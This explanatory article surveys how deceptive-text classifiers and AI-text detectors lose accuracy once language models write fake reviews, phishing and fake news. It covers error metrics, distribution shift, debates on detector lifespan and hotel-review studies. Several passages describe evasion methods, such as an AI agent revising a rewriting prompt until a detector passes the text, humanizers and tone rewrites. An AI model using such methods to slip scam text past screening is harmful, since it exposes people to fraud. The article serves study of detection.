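# How quickly detectors of deceptive text lose accuracy once language models write the deception

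## What detectors of deceptive text measure and how they lose accuracy

Online shops, email providers and social networks use software to scan incoming text for deception, such as reviews by people who never owned the product, phishing emails that imitate a bank or an employer to steal a password, and invented news stories. Researchers trained the early detectors on deceptive text written by people. Since ChatGPT made large language models widely available in late 2022, scammers have been able to use these programs to generate or rewrite their text. Detectors then have to classify text unlike anything in their training data. How much accuracy they lose, and how fast, depends a good deal on what they measure.

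People often confuse two kinds of detector. A deception classifier labels a text as deceptive or honest, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it, while an AI-text detector labels a text as human-written or machine-written, regardless of whether it is deceptive.

### How a deception classifier works

Building a detector starts with texts already known to be honest or deceptive. For *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021) recruited 1,169 people online to write smartphone reviews. Some reviews were sincere, some stated the opposite of the writer's opinion, and some were about phones the writer had never owned. The next step is to turn each text into numbers. Soldner and colleagues counted single words, word pairs and parts of speech, and calculated the share of words in psychological categories such as money or the past. A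 learning algorithm then searches for the combination of these numbers that best separates the deceptive texts from the honest ones. In the simplest case, it gives every word a weight, and a text's score is the sum of its words' weights.

Newer detectors replace the counting with a pretrained language model. The developer takes a small model such as RoBERTa, adds an output layer that gives the probability that a text is deceptive, and fine-tunes the model by adjusting its parameters on the labelled texts. Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a text counts as deceptive. A fixed detector is one whose parameters and threshold do not change after it goes into service.

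Nothing in this procedure refers to lying. The algorithm keeps any feature that separates the deceptive examples from the honest ones, such as urgency. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, used ChatGPT to produce 146 office emails, 69 of them phishing. Urgent language occurs in 43 of the phishing emails and 8 of the 77 legitimate ones, so if a program flagged only urgent emails, 43 of the 51 it flagged would be phishing. The team built part of that gap in on purpose, and the exact rates are a poor guide to real mailboxes. Still, a simple classifier sorted 77% of the emails correctly without access to their wording, using only six yes/no features (link, attachment, generic greeting, urgency, outside sender, request for personal information). None of these features is itself a lie, and a legitimate payroll email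 about a real Friday deadline could be flagged for its urgency too.

Fake news detectors often rely on tone. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a Llama model sort political articles into real and fake, then had a language model rewrite the articles in a neutral tone without changing any facts. Of the 22 fake articles the Llama model had caught, it classified 10 as real after the rewrite. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh and Goyal (2026) found that sensational rewrites made three small open models far less accurate, in the worst case less accurate than guessing, with no drop in their stated confidence. Sober rewrites did little harm. The two studies disagree about whether neutral or sensational rewrites reduce accuracy more, perhaps because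 they rewrote different mixes of true and false articles. Both results are consistent with a model that treats a calm tone as a sign of truth and an excited tone as a sign of fakery.

Soldner and colleagues measured how much of a classifier's apparent success can come from something other than detecting deceit. When recruited phone owners wrote both the fake and the sincere reviews, so that only honesty differed, the classifier was right 60 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the sincere reviews with ones from Amazon, accuracy rose to between 84 and 87%. The classifier was about as accurate at telling sincere Amazon reviews from sincere recruited ones, so it had mostly learned where a review came from. Some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake despite their verified-purchase mark, which makes the comparison slightly less certain. In several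 earlier datasets, including an influential 2011 set of hotel reviews, the deceptive and sincere texts also came from different sources.

Cues to deception transfer poorly even from one set of human-written lies to another. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) describes classifiers trained on all but one of several English-language deception datasets and tested on the one left out. The study found no shared set of features that indicated deception, and in the worst case accuracy was 33%, well below chance.

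### Who wrote it is a separate matter

AI-text detectors are usually trained in much the same way as detectors of deceptive text, but on examples labelled by whether a person or a machine wrote them. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to collect text from before 2022, when hardly anyone wrote with language models, and have a model rewrite each piece, so that every human original has a machine-written version. Other AI-text detectors don't use labelled examples. They measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that machines write more predictable prose than people do.

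Whether a text is false and whether a model wrote it are separate labels that can occur in any combination. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), a study of social media posts about disasters, gives the obvious examples: a person spreads a false rumour, a model accurately restates an official warning, and a genuine victim has a model fix the grammar of a message. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) makes a related criticism of experiments in which people sort news into real and fake. These experiments class a machine's paraphrase of a true story as fake, although nothing in it is false.

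The clearest demonstration comes from *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019), in which Schuster, Shah and colleagues fine-tuned one detector, Grover, both to recognise machine-written text and to recognise false text. Grover could tell with 95% accuracy whether a newspaper article ended in one machine-written sentence. It separated true machine-written sentences from false ones with only 71% accuracy, and managed 62% on short answers. When the researchers reversed two statements in a human-written article by deleting one "not" and inserting another, Grover's accuracy was 53%, close to chance. They suggest that people write differently when they lie, whereas a language model's style stays the same whether the content is true or false. The models in that experiment are now outdated, but falsehoods from better models are probably no easier to recognise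 by style.

It is also unclear what an AI-text detector should detect. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no agreed definition of LLM-generated text. One definition they cite includes any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would cover a person's own essay after a grammar check.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a shop runs a deception classifier over 1,000 reviews, of which 100 are fake. These figures are invented.

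| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest reviews | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate (also called recall or the true positive rate) is the share of fakes that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of honest reviews that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, or 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. Many papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 for the deceptive class and the F1 for the honest class. Plain accuracy is 93.5%, only 3.5 points higher than a program would score by passing every review.

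AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake review higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is a good measure for comparing detectors, but a poor guide to how one will perform in use, because it doesn't take into account the threshold for flagging a text. In the phishing test by Winokur and colleagues, a word-weight classifier ranked the emails well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but detected only 55% of the phishing at its threshold.

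AI-text detectors pick up accidental cues, just as deception classifiers do, so a respectable AUROC does not show that a detector measures what it should. Zhou and Zhan gave a classifier only seven surface features of disaster posts, such as hashtags, links, user mentions and length, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78 at telling machine-written posts from human ones. When they evened out such differences between the two groups, the AUROC of a detector they had trained on full text fell from 0.73 to 0.59. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports the same weakness on two standard benchmarks, where the features that drive the verdicts differ markedly from one dataset to the other.

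A detection rate means almost nothing unless we also know how often the detector flags human writing, because a program that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Some real detectors come close to this. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have written much of it. Four AI-text detectors based on simple word statistics flagged at least 99.8% of these documents as machine-written, while another detector flagged 0.2%. Changing the threshold alone can make that much difference. In a table that *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces from an earlier benchmark, one detector wrongly flags every human text at a threshold of 0.25, 21% of them at 0.75, and 0.05% at 0.95. Commercial products have a milder form of the problem. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports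 that GPTZero's false alarm rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers relaxed the confidence threshold and counted "mixed" verdicts as AI.

Sound practice is to fix the false alarm rate, for example at 5%, and then report the detection rate at that setting. Zhou and Zhan set their thresholds to keep false alarms low, and the best of fourteen ready-made detector configurations caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts.

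How far to trust a detector's flag depends on the share of texts that are machine-written, as well as on the detection and false alarm rates. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an AI-text detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 student essays of which 1% are machine-written, it raises 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are machine-written, 95% of its flags are correct.

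### Three ways to lose accuracy

A fixed detector can get worse without anyone touching it. What gets worse depends on what has changed around it.

Most discussion concerns changes in the deceptive text. A phishing filter that relies on bad spelling detects fewer phishing emails when a language model writes them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of machine-written phishing, lists having fewer overt grammar and spelling errors as one way such emails evade detection. The filter's false alarm rate stays the same because honest mail has not changed.

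How much accuracy detectors can lose depends on whether the difference between deceptive and honest text has only changed or has also shrunk. Statisticians measure the difference between two sources of text by their total variation distance, which is 0 if every text is equally likely to come from either source and 1 if no text could come from both. When both sources are equally common, no detector can have an average error below ½ × (1 − total variation distance). Schnell derives this limit for human and machine writing, but it holds for any two sources. At a distance of 0.6, even the best possible detector is wrong 20% of the time. A detector that isn't retrained usually has a higher error than the limit. Retraining can bring the error down to the limit, but no detector that reads only the text can go below it.

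Honest text also changes over time, which raises the false alarm rate. Ren and colleagues trained an AI-text detector on scientific abstracts from 2010 and tested it on abstracts from later years up to 2020, all written before ChatGPT. It recognised 85.9% of human sentences as human in 2010 and 73.4% in 2020, so the false alarm rate rose from about 14% to about 27% without anyone trying to evade detection. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, assume that human writing stays roughly the same over several semesters. That seems reasonable for the 2010s, when the false alarm rate rose by a little more than one percentage point a year.

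Relying on a deception classifier that learned what honest writing looks like from 2015 text is riskier now, because honest writers increasingly let a model polish their sentences. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022, and that the share has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year. The estimate covers web pages, not reviews or emails, and the share was only about 12% on the most heavily linked sites.

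An AI-text detector can also become a poor detector of deceit while still identifying machine-written text perfectly. This happens when the link between machine authorship and deceit weakens, as an example with invented figures shows. A shop has 1,000 reviews, of which 100 are fake, and machines wrote 80 of the fakes. The shop uses an AI-text detector that never makes a mistake, and treats every flagged review as fake. If machines wrote 2% of the honest reviews, the detector flags 18 honest reviews along with the 80 fakes, so 82% of flagged reviews are fake. If more honest reviewers then adopt the same tools, and machines write 30% of honest reviews, the detector flags 270 honest reviews along with the same 80 fakes, and only 23% of flagged reviews are fake. The detector still catches 80% of the fakes, so a test that reported only the detection rate would show no loss.

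If f is the share of reviews that are fake, m the share of fakes that are machine-written and h the share of honest reviews that are machine-written, the probability that a flagged review is fake is f·m / (f·m + (1 − f)·h). With the figures above, half the flagged reviews are honest once h reaches about 9%. At h = 80%, 10% of flagged reviews are fake, which is no better than picking reviews at random.

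Schuster and colleagues warned of this in 2019, when honest uses of language models were still rare. On their question-answering test, Grover scored 83% when all the true answers came from people, and 71% when both true and false answers came from a machine. Much of that difference probably reflects the assumption that nobody uses a language model honestly. A deception classifier trained on machine-written fakes and human-written honest reviews will probably learn to detect authorship, much as the classifier in the Amazon experiment learned to detect origin. Making an AI-text detector more accurate doesn't solve this problem, because machine-written text can be honest.

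### The transfer test

Distribution shift is a difference between the text a detector was trained on and the text it now has to classify, whether the deceptive or the honest text has changed. Researchers measure its effect with a transfer test, in which they train a detector on one source of text and test it unchanged on another. To measure the effect of language models, they train the detector on human-written fakes and test it on machine-written ones. The loss is the detector's score on new human-written fakes minus its score on machine-written fakes.

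How to interpret such a drop depends on what else differs between the training and test texts. Kristanto and colleagues trained AI-text detectors on output from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, then tested them on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and machine paraphrases. Their combination of three detectors reached 94.2% accuracy. But the human texts also changed, from a mix of news, encyclopedia entries and scientific abstracts in training to only scientific articles in testing, so the result reflects changes in both the machine and the subject matter. This problem is greater for deception classifiers, which transfer poorly even between datasets of human-written text. Measuring how much of a drop is due to machine authorship therefore requires a comparison between human-written datasets. A transfer test also needs honest texts that a machine has written or polished, because without them it cannot show whether the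 link between machine authorship and deceit is weakening.

Reporting AUROC alongside the detection rate helps show why a detector has lost accuracy. If the detection rate falls but AUROC holds steady, more deceptive texts are scoring below the threshold, and a new threshold may be enough. If both fall, the cue the detector relies on no longer separates deceptive from truthful text as well.

Learning theory sets an upper limit on a detector's error on new text. In the form that Kristanto and colleagues use, that error is at most the error on the old text, plus a term that grows with the distance between the two, plus the combined error of the best single classifier for both. The limit is a poor forecast because a large distance allows accuracy to collapse but doesn't guarantee it, which is why people test detectors on the new text.

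How the machine-written texts were produced also matters. In plain rewriting, someone has a language model rephrase or polish a text without trying to fool a particular detector. In the mildest case in Zhou and Zhan's dataset, for example, the model may correct only spelling, grammar and punctuation. Targeted rewriting is meant to get past a particular detector or a particular kind of judge. Tahmasebi and colleagues targeted fake-news classifiers in general by having a model make true stories sound negative and fake ones positive. The macro F1 of a fine-tuned RoBERTa fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on a test set of only 90 articles. Changed facts may account for some of that drop, because an expert who checked 30 of the rewrites found that all the neutral ones were faithful but some of the negative ones had been altered, mostly in their quotations.

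Ren and colleagues targeted individual detectors by having an AI agent write a rewriting prompt, check the detector's verdicts on the results, and revise the prompt until the text reliably passed. Such targeted rewriting measures how much accuracy a detector loses when someone is trying to evade it, while plain rewriting measures the loss when no one is. Mistaking one result for the other can make a detector look much more or less reliable than it is.

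### Months, releases and rounds

The rate at which a detector loses accuracy has no single unit. Honest writing changes gradually, so it makes sense to measure the resulting loss in months or years. Model turnover, the replacement of the language models in use by newer versions, happens in steps. A detector may stay accurate between two releases and become less accurate at the next, in which case the number of releases over which it stays accurate is more informative than its age.

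When writers adapt to a detector, its loss of accuracy is measured in rounds. In each round, the owner deploys the detector, the writer finds a rewriting that passes, and the owner retrains. Ren and colleagues describe this as a game in which a fixed detector always moves first. The writer can submit drafts until one passes, while the owner has to collect and label examples of the new trick before retraining. Rounds have no set length in days. A detector that nobody attacks may go a year without completing one, and its good record over that year doesn't show how it would do against a writer who can see its verdicts.

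## Three views of how long a detector lasts

People who build, test and criticise detectors disagree about how long one stays useful. The short-life view is that any fixed detector soon fails, because writers adapt to it and language models keep improving. The maintenance view is that a detector stays accurate as long as its owner keeps updating it. The other-signals view is that neither point matters much, because checking a text's wording was never the main defence against deception. Most of the debate between the first two views is about AI-text detectors, so the arguments need some adjustment before they apply to detectors of fake reviews or phishing.

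### The short-life view

The computer security writer Bruce Schneier took this view early, doubting in his blog post *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Schneier on Security, 2023) that detectors would "win this arms race". He gives almost no argument of his own and mostly quotes OpenAI, which reported that no detector had proved reliable, that its own detector had labelled Shakespeare as machine-written, and that students could evade detection with small edits.

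Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a fuller case on the same blog in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026). They doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human writing from machine writing. One example they give is the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were machine-written. It later reopened and claims to have an adequate way to sort stories, but Schneier and Sanders point out that nobody knows how long it will work. They advise magazines that want only human authors to accept work only from writers they trust, which means no longer relying on the text to judge whether a human wrote it.

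Much of the reasoning is about timing, since the owner of a fixed detector has to deploy it before deceivers adapt to it. Tewari (2025), a statistician at the University of Michigan, adds in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way to tell* that a detector has to be public to be useful, and that public access makes it easier to evade. The same applies to detectors of deception, because a phisher can open a mailbox with the victim's email provider and send drafts to it, and a seller of fake reviews can see which ones stay up.

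Evading a detector also takes far less effort than retraining one. A language model can write another draft in seconds, and a prompt that works once may work for thousands of messages. Tewari concludes that detectors inevitably lag behind. Ren and colleagues argue that retraining once doesn't end the problem, because the writer can adapt to the new version.

The rest of the case doesn't depend on anyone trying to evade detection. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of text that people wrote, so better prediction should bring its output closer to human writing. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) describes this as a reduction in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human text and is zero when the two match. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between human and machine text, which limits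 the accuracy of any detector, is at most √(D/2). With equal amounts of both kinds of text, the best possible detector is right at most 55% of the time if D falls to 0.02, which makes the distance at most 0.1, and can only guess if D falls to 0.

A deception classifier relies on the distance between deceptive and honest text, so the argument also applies to it if scammers can get a model to imitate honest text closely. A model trained on many phone reviews can praise a phone in the words real owners use. The fake review may then differ from an honest one only in whether its claims are true, such as the claim that the battery lasts two days, and a classifier that reads just the wording can't check that.

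### The maintenance view

Advocates of maintenance largely agree that a detector won't last if it isn't updated. Plagiarism Detector, a small vendor, says that detectors retrained once a year or less are "effectively museum pieces within a year" and recommends retraining more often.

On this view, machine text remains distinguishable from human text. A detector that fails on a new model is relying on an outdated difference, and it could still learn others. Ren and colleagues explain that many rules may perfectly separate the human and machine texts in a training set, while only some of those rules also work on text from a later model. Suppose the machine texts in the training set overuse the word "delve" and also have unusually even sentence lengths. A detector that relies on "delve" will fail when a new model drops the word. Retraining the detector on examples from that model would make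 it rely more on sentence length.

Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram, gives a reason to expect that model-written text will remain different from human writing. In The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away*, he argues that models may be better than the average person at grammar and logic but are far more uniform. A hundred arguments from a model on one topic will be much alike, whereas people's arguments vary widely. In *How AI detection actually works, with Pangram's Max Spero*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, he adds that new models tend to write like older ones because developers train them on the same web archives and sometimes on the output of ChatGPT or Claude. A detector trained on older models can therefore often recognise text from a new one.

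Advocates of maintenance can also answer part of the mathematical argument. After training a chatbot to predict human text, developers reward answers that people rate highly, which can pull its prose away from ordinary human writing. Longer texts also allow higher accuracy, because the divergence adds up from word to word. At 0.001 per word, D is 0.02 for a 20-word message, as in the example above, and 1 for a 1,000-word article, which raises the ceiling on accuracy from 55% to about 85%. Real detectors may not reach that ceiling, though, and many reviews and phishing emails are short.

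Bradley Emi (2025), Pangram's chief technology officer, writes in *Pangram is the only AI detector that outperforms human experts* that an automated system collects text from new models as soon as they come out. The company also looks for the texts its detector gets most wrong, generates machine texts that closely resemble the human ones, and retrains until the errors disappear. According to Emi, each added model makes the detector generalise better, and newer models are often easier to detect than their predecessors. If he is right, upkeep should get easier over time, the opposite of what the short-life view predicts. Other vendors also update their detectors for new models. Plagiarism Detector promises to add every major new model within four weeks, and Napier (2025) reports in *GPTZero detects GPT-5 even better in our August update* that GPTZero trained on GPT-5's output in the month the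 model was released.

Spero concedes on Complex Systems that someone could train a model to write in practically any way, so Pangram concentrates on the couple of dozen leading models that people use rather than on every conceivable one. He has more trouble with "humanizers", programs that rewrite machine text to disguise it. He expects either a long contest in which detectors and humanizers keep adapting to each other, or a detector general enough that no simple humanizer gets past it.

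Writing for Pangram, Roitman (2025) argues in *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* that pessimism like that in Schneier's 2023 post came from early tools, which measured how predictable a text was and didn't improve as models changed. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy, and many school administrators concluded that if OpenAI couldn't build one, probably nobody could.

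Emi, Spero and Roitman all speak for Pangram, which profits if customers believe them. Even the admission that detectors need constant updating helps to sell subscriptions. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that the company received nine million dollars in venture funding in July 2026 and that the newsletter platform Substack had made a deal to let readers scan posts with Pangram's detector. The Decoder reports that the company's revenue grew 35-fold in a year.

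Later events have also undercut the company's confidence. In August 2025, Emi wrote in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?* that Pangram had not been seen to fail on any language model. In May 2026, Pangram released an update aimed at text from the newest models. Its detector had been classifying some of that text as human. An advocate of maintenance can say that the system worked as intended, but customers who relied on the detector before the update had a less accurate tool than they had reason to expect.

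Some researchers with no commercial stake hold a more cautious version of the view. Jabarian and Imas (2025), of the University of Chicago, gave commercial detectors a mostly favourable audit in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, but they don't expect the results to last. They want routine public audits, similar to stress tests for banks, so that users can reset thresholds before abuse spreads. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, argue that a detector's owners have to re-establish its reliability as models change. They would judge whether a detector still works by which models have come out since its last check, not by how much time has passed.

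### The other-signals view

Patrick McKenzie, who hosts Complex Systems, draws his lesson from email spam. If spammers can send unlimited messages, even a filter that is 99.99% accurate is inadequate, because it would let 100,000 of every billion spam messages into people's inboxes. He says the solution was to combine filtering with sender reputation. Senders put something valuable at stake, such as an internet address with a good record, and lose it if they send spam too often. A language model makes messages easier to write, but it doesn't make a good record easier to replace. Spero agrees that reputation will be very important, so this view is compatible with the maintenance view.

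Microsoft (2025) makes a similar argument about phishing. Whether a person or a language model writes the message, the attacker still has to send it from an account and get the victim to a web page hosted somewhere. Microsoft's email filter uses signals such as suspicious domains, redirects and odd delivery patterns, which the company describes as largely unaffected by an attacker's use of AI. Its example is a campaign from August 2025 that the filter blocked. The email carried an image file named to look like a PDF, and the file led to a domain known to be associated with phishing.

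Microsoft sells the filter, and its example only partly fits the argument. The company thinks a language model wrote the code hidden in the attachment, but a person may have written the email itself. The email also came from the hacked account of a real small business, so a check of the sender's reputation alone might well have passed it.

Microsoft's argument about email would also apply to reviews and news. A shop can check whether a reviewer's account bought the product. Faking that record requires buying the product, or at least arranging a purchase, and fluent prose doesn't lower the price. A fact-checker can compare a story's claims with what happened, and better writing can't make a false claim true. But sellers can refund the purchases of people they pay for reviews, and fact-checking is slow and needs someone who can find out the truth.

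The most reassuring remark comes from Asaf Cidon, a computer scientist at Columbia University who worked on a study of malicious email with the security company Barracuda. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports him as saying that nobody should be concerned about AI-generated spam as long as it stays text. The article paraphrases him and gives no reason. He may have had links and sender identity in mind, but that is a guess. He was much more worried about cheap voice cloning, which he feared would make impersonation far more effective. His student Wei Hao told Shein that attackers were using AI mainly to evade spam filters and remove errors. If so, the attackers at least believe that wording still affects whether a message gets through.

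### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether machine writing removes cues or adds them. Pessimists expect spelling mistakes to vanish and the prose to become more human. Spero expects uniformity to reveal that a machine wrote the text, and Microsoft similarly regards long-winded names and redundant logic in code as signs of a language model. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) presents both ideas, describing detection methods that assume machine text has a less varied vocabulary than human text and citing theoretical work suggesting that the gap they depend on may close.

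Part of this dispute goes away once we separate deception classifiers from AI-text detectors. When a scammer uses a language model to write a phishing email, the email may no longer have the clumsy spelling typical of older scams, but it may have a uniform style that shows a machine wrote it. A deception classifier trained on older phishing would then get worse at catching these emails, while an AI-text detector would get better. How much the AI-text detector can compensate depends on how many honest people use the same models to write email.

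The views also imply different patterns of loss. If models converge steadily on human writing, accuracy should fall a little with each release, and an annual check might be enough. Nakajima and Mizuno report that losses cluster at a few changes of model instead of building up with age. In that case, an owner who retrains a detector on a fixed schedule could retrain several times with little need and still be too late for a release that causes a large loss. Emi's claim that detectors generalise to new models fits the periods between these losses, and a developer who tests only during those periods could easily become overconfident.

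How long a detector lasts also depends on who adapts last. Ren and colleagues think a detector can keep up only if it "moves last". They propose test-time adaptation, which updates the detector using the unlabelled texts it is currently judging. Brad Templeton, in a comment on the blog Schneier on Security, suggested that detectors already have the last move because their developers can improve them after a text is written. A student who hands in a machine-written essay has to evade future detectors as well as today's. This argument is good where late detection still has consequences, such as when a degree can be revoked or a fake review taken down. It is much less useful against phishing, where the damage is done once the victim has typed in a password.

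The cost of updating a detector depends on which examples the developer needs. Machine text is cheap, and its label is certain because the developer generated it. Recent human text is expensive. Ren and colleagues point out that writing from before 2022 is increasingly dated, while anything newer may come from a machine, so developers may have to pay writers and find a way to make sure they don't use a language model. Nakajima and Mizuno add that each update may also need testing on text from older models, because that text is still in circulation. The Decoder reports that Pangram's latest version costs customers $0.05 per 100 words, two to ten times the previous price. At that rate, checking a million 100-word reviews costs $50,000. The price may reflect demand as much as the cost of upkeep.

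Deception classifiers are probably harder to update than AI-text detectors. A developer can generate any number of fake reviews with a model, but can't be sure that real scammers use similar prompts. Someone also has to verify that the honest examples are honest, whether a person or a model wrote them.

Finally, the views differ on whether detectors that lose accuracy in the laboratory also lose it in use. Most laboratory tests give a detector only the text. If the other-signals view is right, a text classifier could do badly on such a test without much more phishing reaching inboxes, because filters in use also check the link and the sender. A pessimist can reply that laboratory tests may be too easy. Nakajima and Mizuno trained and tested their detectors on the same kind of scientific abstract, which they acknowledge favours detection, and nobody was trying to evade those detectors. Records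 from filters in use won't easily settle the question, because they omit phishing emails that no recipient reported and fake reviews that no shopper doubted. A year with few complaints could mean either that the filter worked or that nobody noticed the deception.

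## Does machine writing hide the signs of a fake review?

Fake reviews are useful for testing whether machine writing removes cues to deception or adds new ones, because researchers have collected reviews of the same hotels from honest guests, people paid to lie and ChatGPT. A review is fake if it doesn't reflect the writer's real opinion. *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (2025) contrasts this with false news, where there is an objective truth to check. A review praising a hotel's lobby is fake if the writer has never been there, even if the lobby really is lovely. A detector that uses only the text has to rely on differences between how people describe real and invented stays.

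### How paid writers gave themselves away

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid 400 people a dollar each to write a fake review of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. They hired the writers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each writer received the hotel's name and website and was told to imagine that a boss in the hotel's marketing department wanted a realistic, positive review. For comparison, the team took 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor. They left out first-time reviewers, whose posts are more likely to be fake, and matched the two sets of reviews for length.

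Three students each judged 160 of the reviews. They were right 53 to 62% of the time, and only the best did significantly better than guessing. All three were too trusting, and none caught more than 36% of the fakes. The best classifier gave weights to words, word pairs and psychological categories of words, and was 89.8% accurate on hotels it hadn't seen in training. It wrongly flagged about 10% of genuine reviews, so if one review in ten were fake, about half of the reviews it flagged would be genuine.

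The words the classifier weighted most heavily suggest why it worked. Honest guests wrote about the bathroom, the floor, the location and prices, while paid writers wrote about vacations, business, husbands, luxury and, above all, Chicago. Ott and colleagues explain this with reality monitoring, a theory from psychology about how people tell real memories from imagined ones. According to the theory, real memories contain more sensory and spatial detail. A guest remembers that the bathroom was small, but someone inventing a stay writes about why people travel and what the hotel advertises, because they know those things without having been there. Even a classifier that used only parts of speech was right 73% of the time, partly because the fake reviews had more of the pronouns and verbs typical of fiction.

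Other cues came from the assignment. Earlier research had found that liars use more negative words and say "I" less often than honest people. These writers used fewer negative words and said "I" more often, probably because they were assigned to praise the hotel and wanted to sound as if they had been there. A fake complaint about a competitor might have quite different cues, even if the same person wrote it.

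The figure of nearly 90% probably overstates how well the classifier detected lying, because the honest reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fakes from Mechanical Turk. The same kind of mismatch inflated accuracy in the smartphone experiment by Soldner and colleagues.

### ChatGPT reviews the same hotels

A language model asked to review a hotel produces the kind of text that usually appears in hotel reviews, and real guests presumably wrote most of the examples it learned from. There is no obvious reason why it should mention the bathroom less often than they do. The signs that a person leaves when inventing a stay could therefore disappear, while the model's own habits provide new signs of a fake review.

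In *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023) compared hotel reviews and news headlines written by ChatGPT with human ones. ChatGPT's text was more analytic, more emotional, more descriptive and harder to read. Across both reviews and headlines, classifiers distinguished machine-written from human-written text with 66 to 86% accuracy. Markowitz and colleagues argue that a machine's account of a personal experience is "inherently deceptive", and that its language differs from that of people who lie on purpose. The claim of inherent deception holds for a review generated from only a hotel's name, but not for one that ChatGPT writes from a guest's notes on a real stay.

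A follow-up, *I Slept Like a Baby* (Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023), included human lies as a separate group. It added 400 ChatGPT reviews of the same hotels to the 800 reviews from 2011. The researchers used programs trained mostly on social media posts to estimate thirteen traits of each writer from the text, including age, gender, empathy and five dimensions of personality. For ChatGPT, the scores only indicate what sort of person usually writes that way. Honest guests and paid writers had similar scores. ChatGPT's reviews scored higher on openness, empathy and emotional stability, and on most traits they varied less from review to review.

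The team trained a separate classifier for each pair of groups, first on the thirteen traits and then on several simpler or richer sets of features. These are the AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Features used | ChatGPT or honest guest | ChatGPT or paid writer | Paid writer or honest guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen traits | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Word count and average word length | 0.981 | 0.957 | 0.585 |
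| Words and short phrases | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.826 |
| RoBERTa's numerical summary of the text | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.959 |

In every row, it was easier to tell ChatGPT from people than to tell lying people from honest ones. ChatGPT had added strong cues to who wrote the review. This was most striking in the second row, where word count and average word length were enough to separate ChatGPT's reviews from honest ones almost perfectly, but barely helped with human lies.

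Some of these cues may come from how the researchers ran the model. They asked for 120 words every time and used settings that discourage repetition, which may have pushed ChatGPT towards longer and rarer words. The settings probably don't explain the differences in traits, because most of those differences were larger under ChatGPT's default settings.

In a side test, Giorgi and colleagues had the newer GPT-4 write reviews of the same hotels. Its estimated age and gender no longer differed significantly from those of the human writers, though its estimated openness and extraversion still did. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 wrote 20 reviews at a time and made them about half as long, but it suggests that a detector that relied on ChatGPT's apparent age would have needed another cue within months.

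Low variety seems to be a more general pattern. For *MAiDE-up*, Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024) collected 10,000 real reviews from Booking.com and had GPT-4 write 10,000 fake ones, in ten languages. The two groups had similar average lengths, 41 and 47 words, but the standard deviation was 46 words for the real reviews and 23 for GPT-4's. This fits Max Spero's argument that model-written text is recognizable because it is too uniform. But the prompt told GPT-4 to keep a consistent style, tone and sentence structure, so the researchers had asked for some of that uniformity.

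### Cues that survive

Some of the cues from 2011 reappear in GPT-4's reviews. Ignat and colleagues found that the real reviews had more words about bathrooms, showers and reception desks, while GPT-4 wrote more about service and comfort. In English, GPT-4 also named the city more often. In the earlier dataset, "bathroom" was a sign of an honest review and "Chicago" was the strongest sign of a fake one.

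The likely reason is that GPT-4 was in much the same position as the paid writers. It had a hotel's name and city but no stay to describe, so it wrote what anyone could write about a hotel in that city. If this is right, the cue comes from missing information and has little to do with the psychology of lying. A scammer could then remove the cue by giving the model more information.

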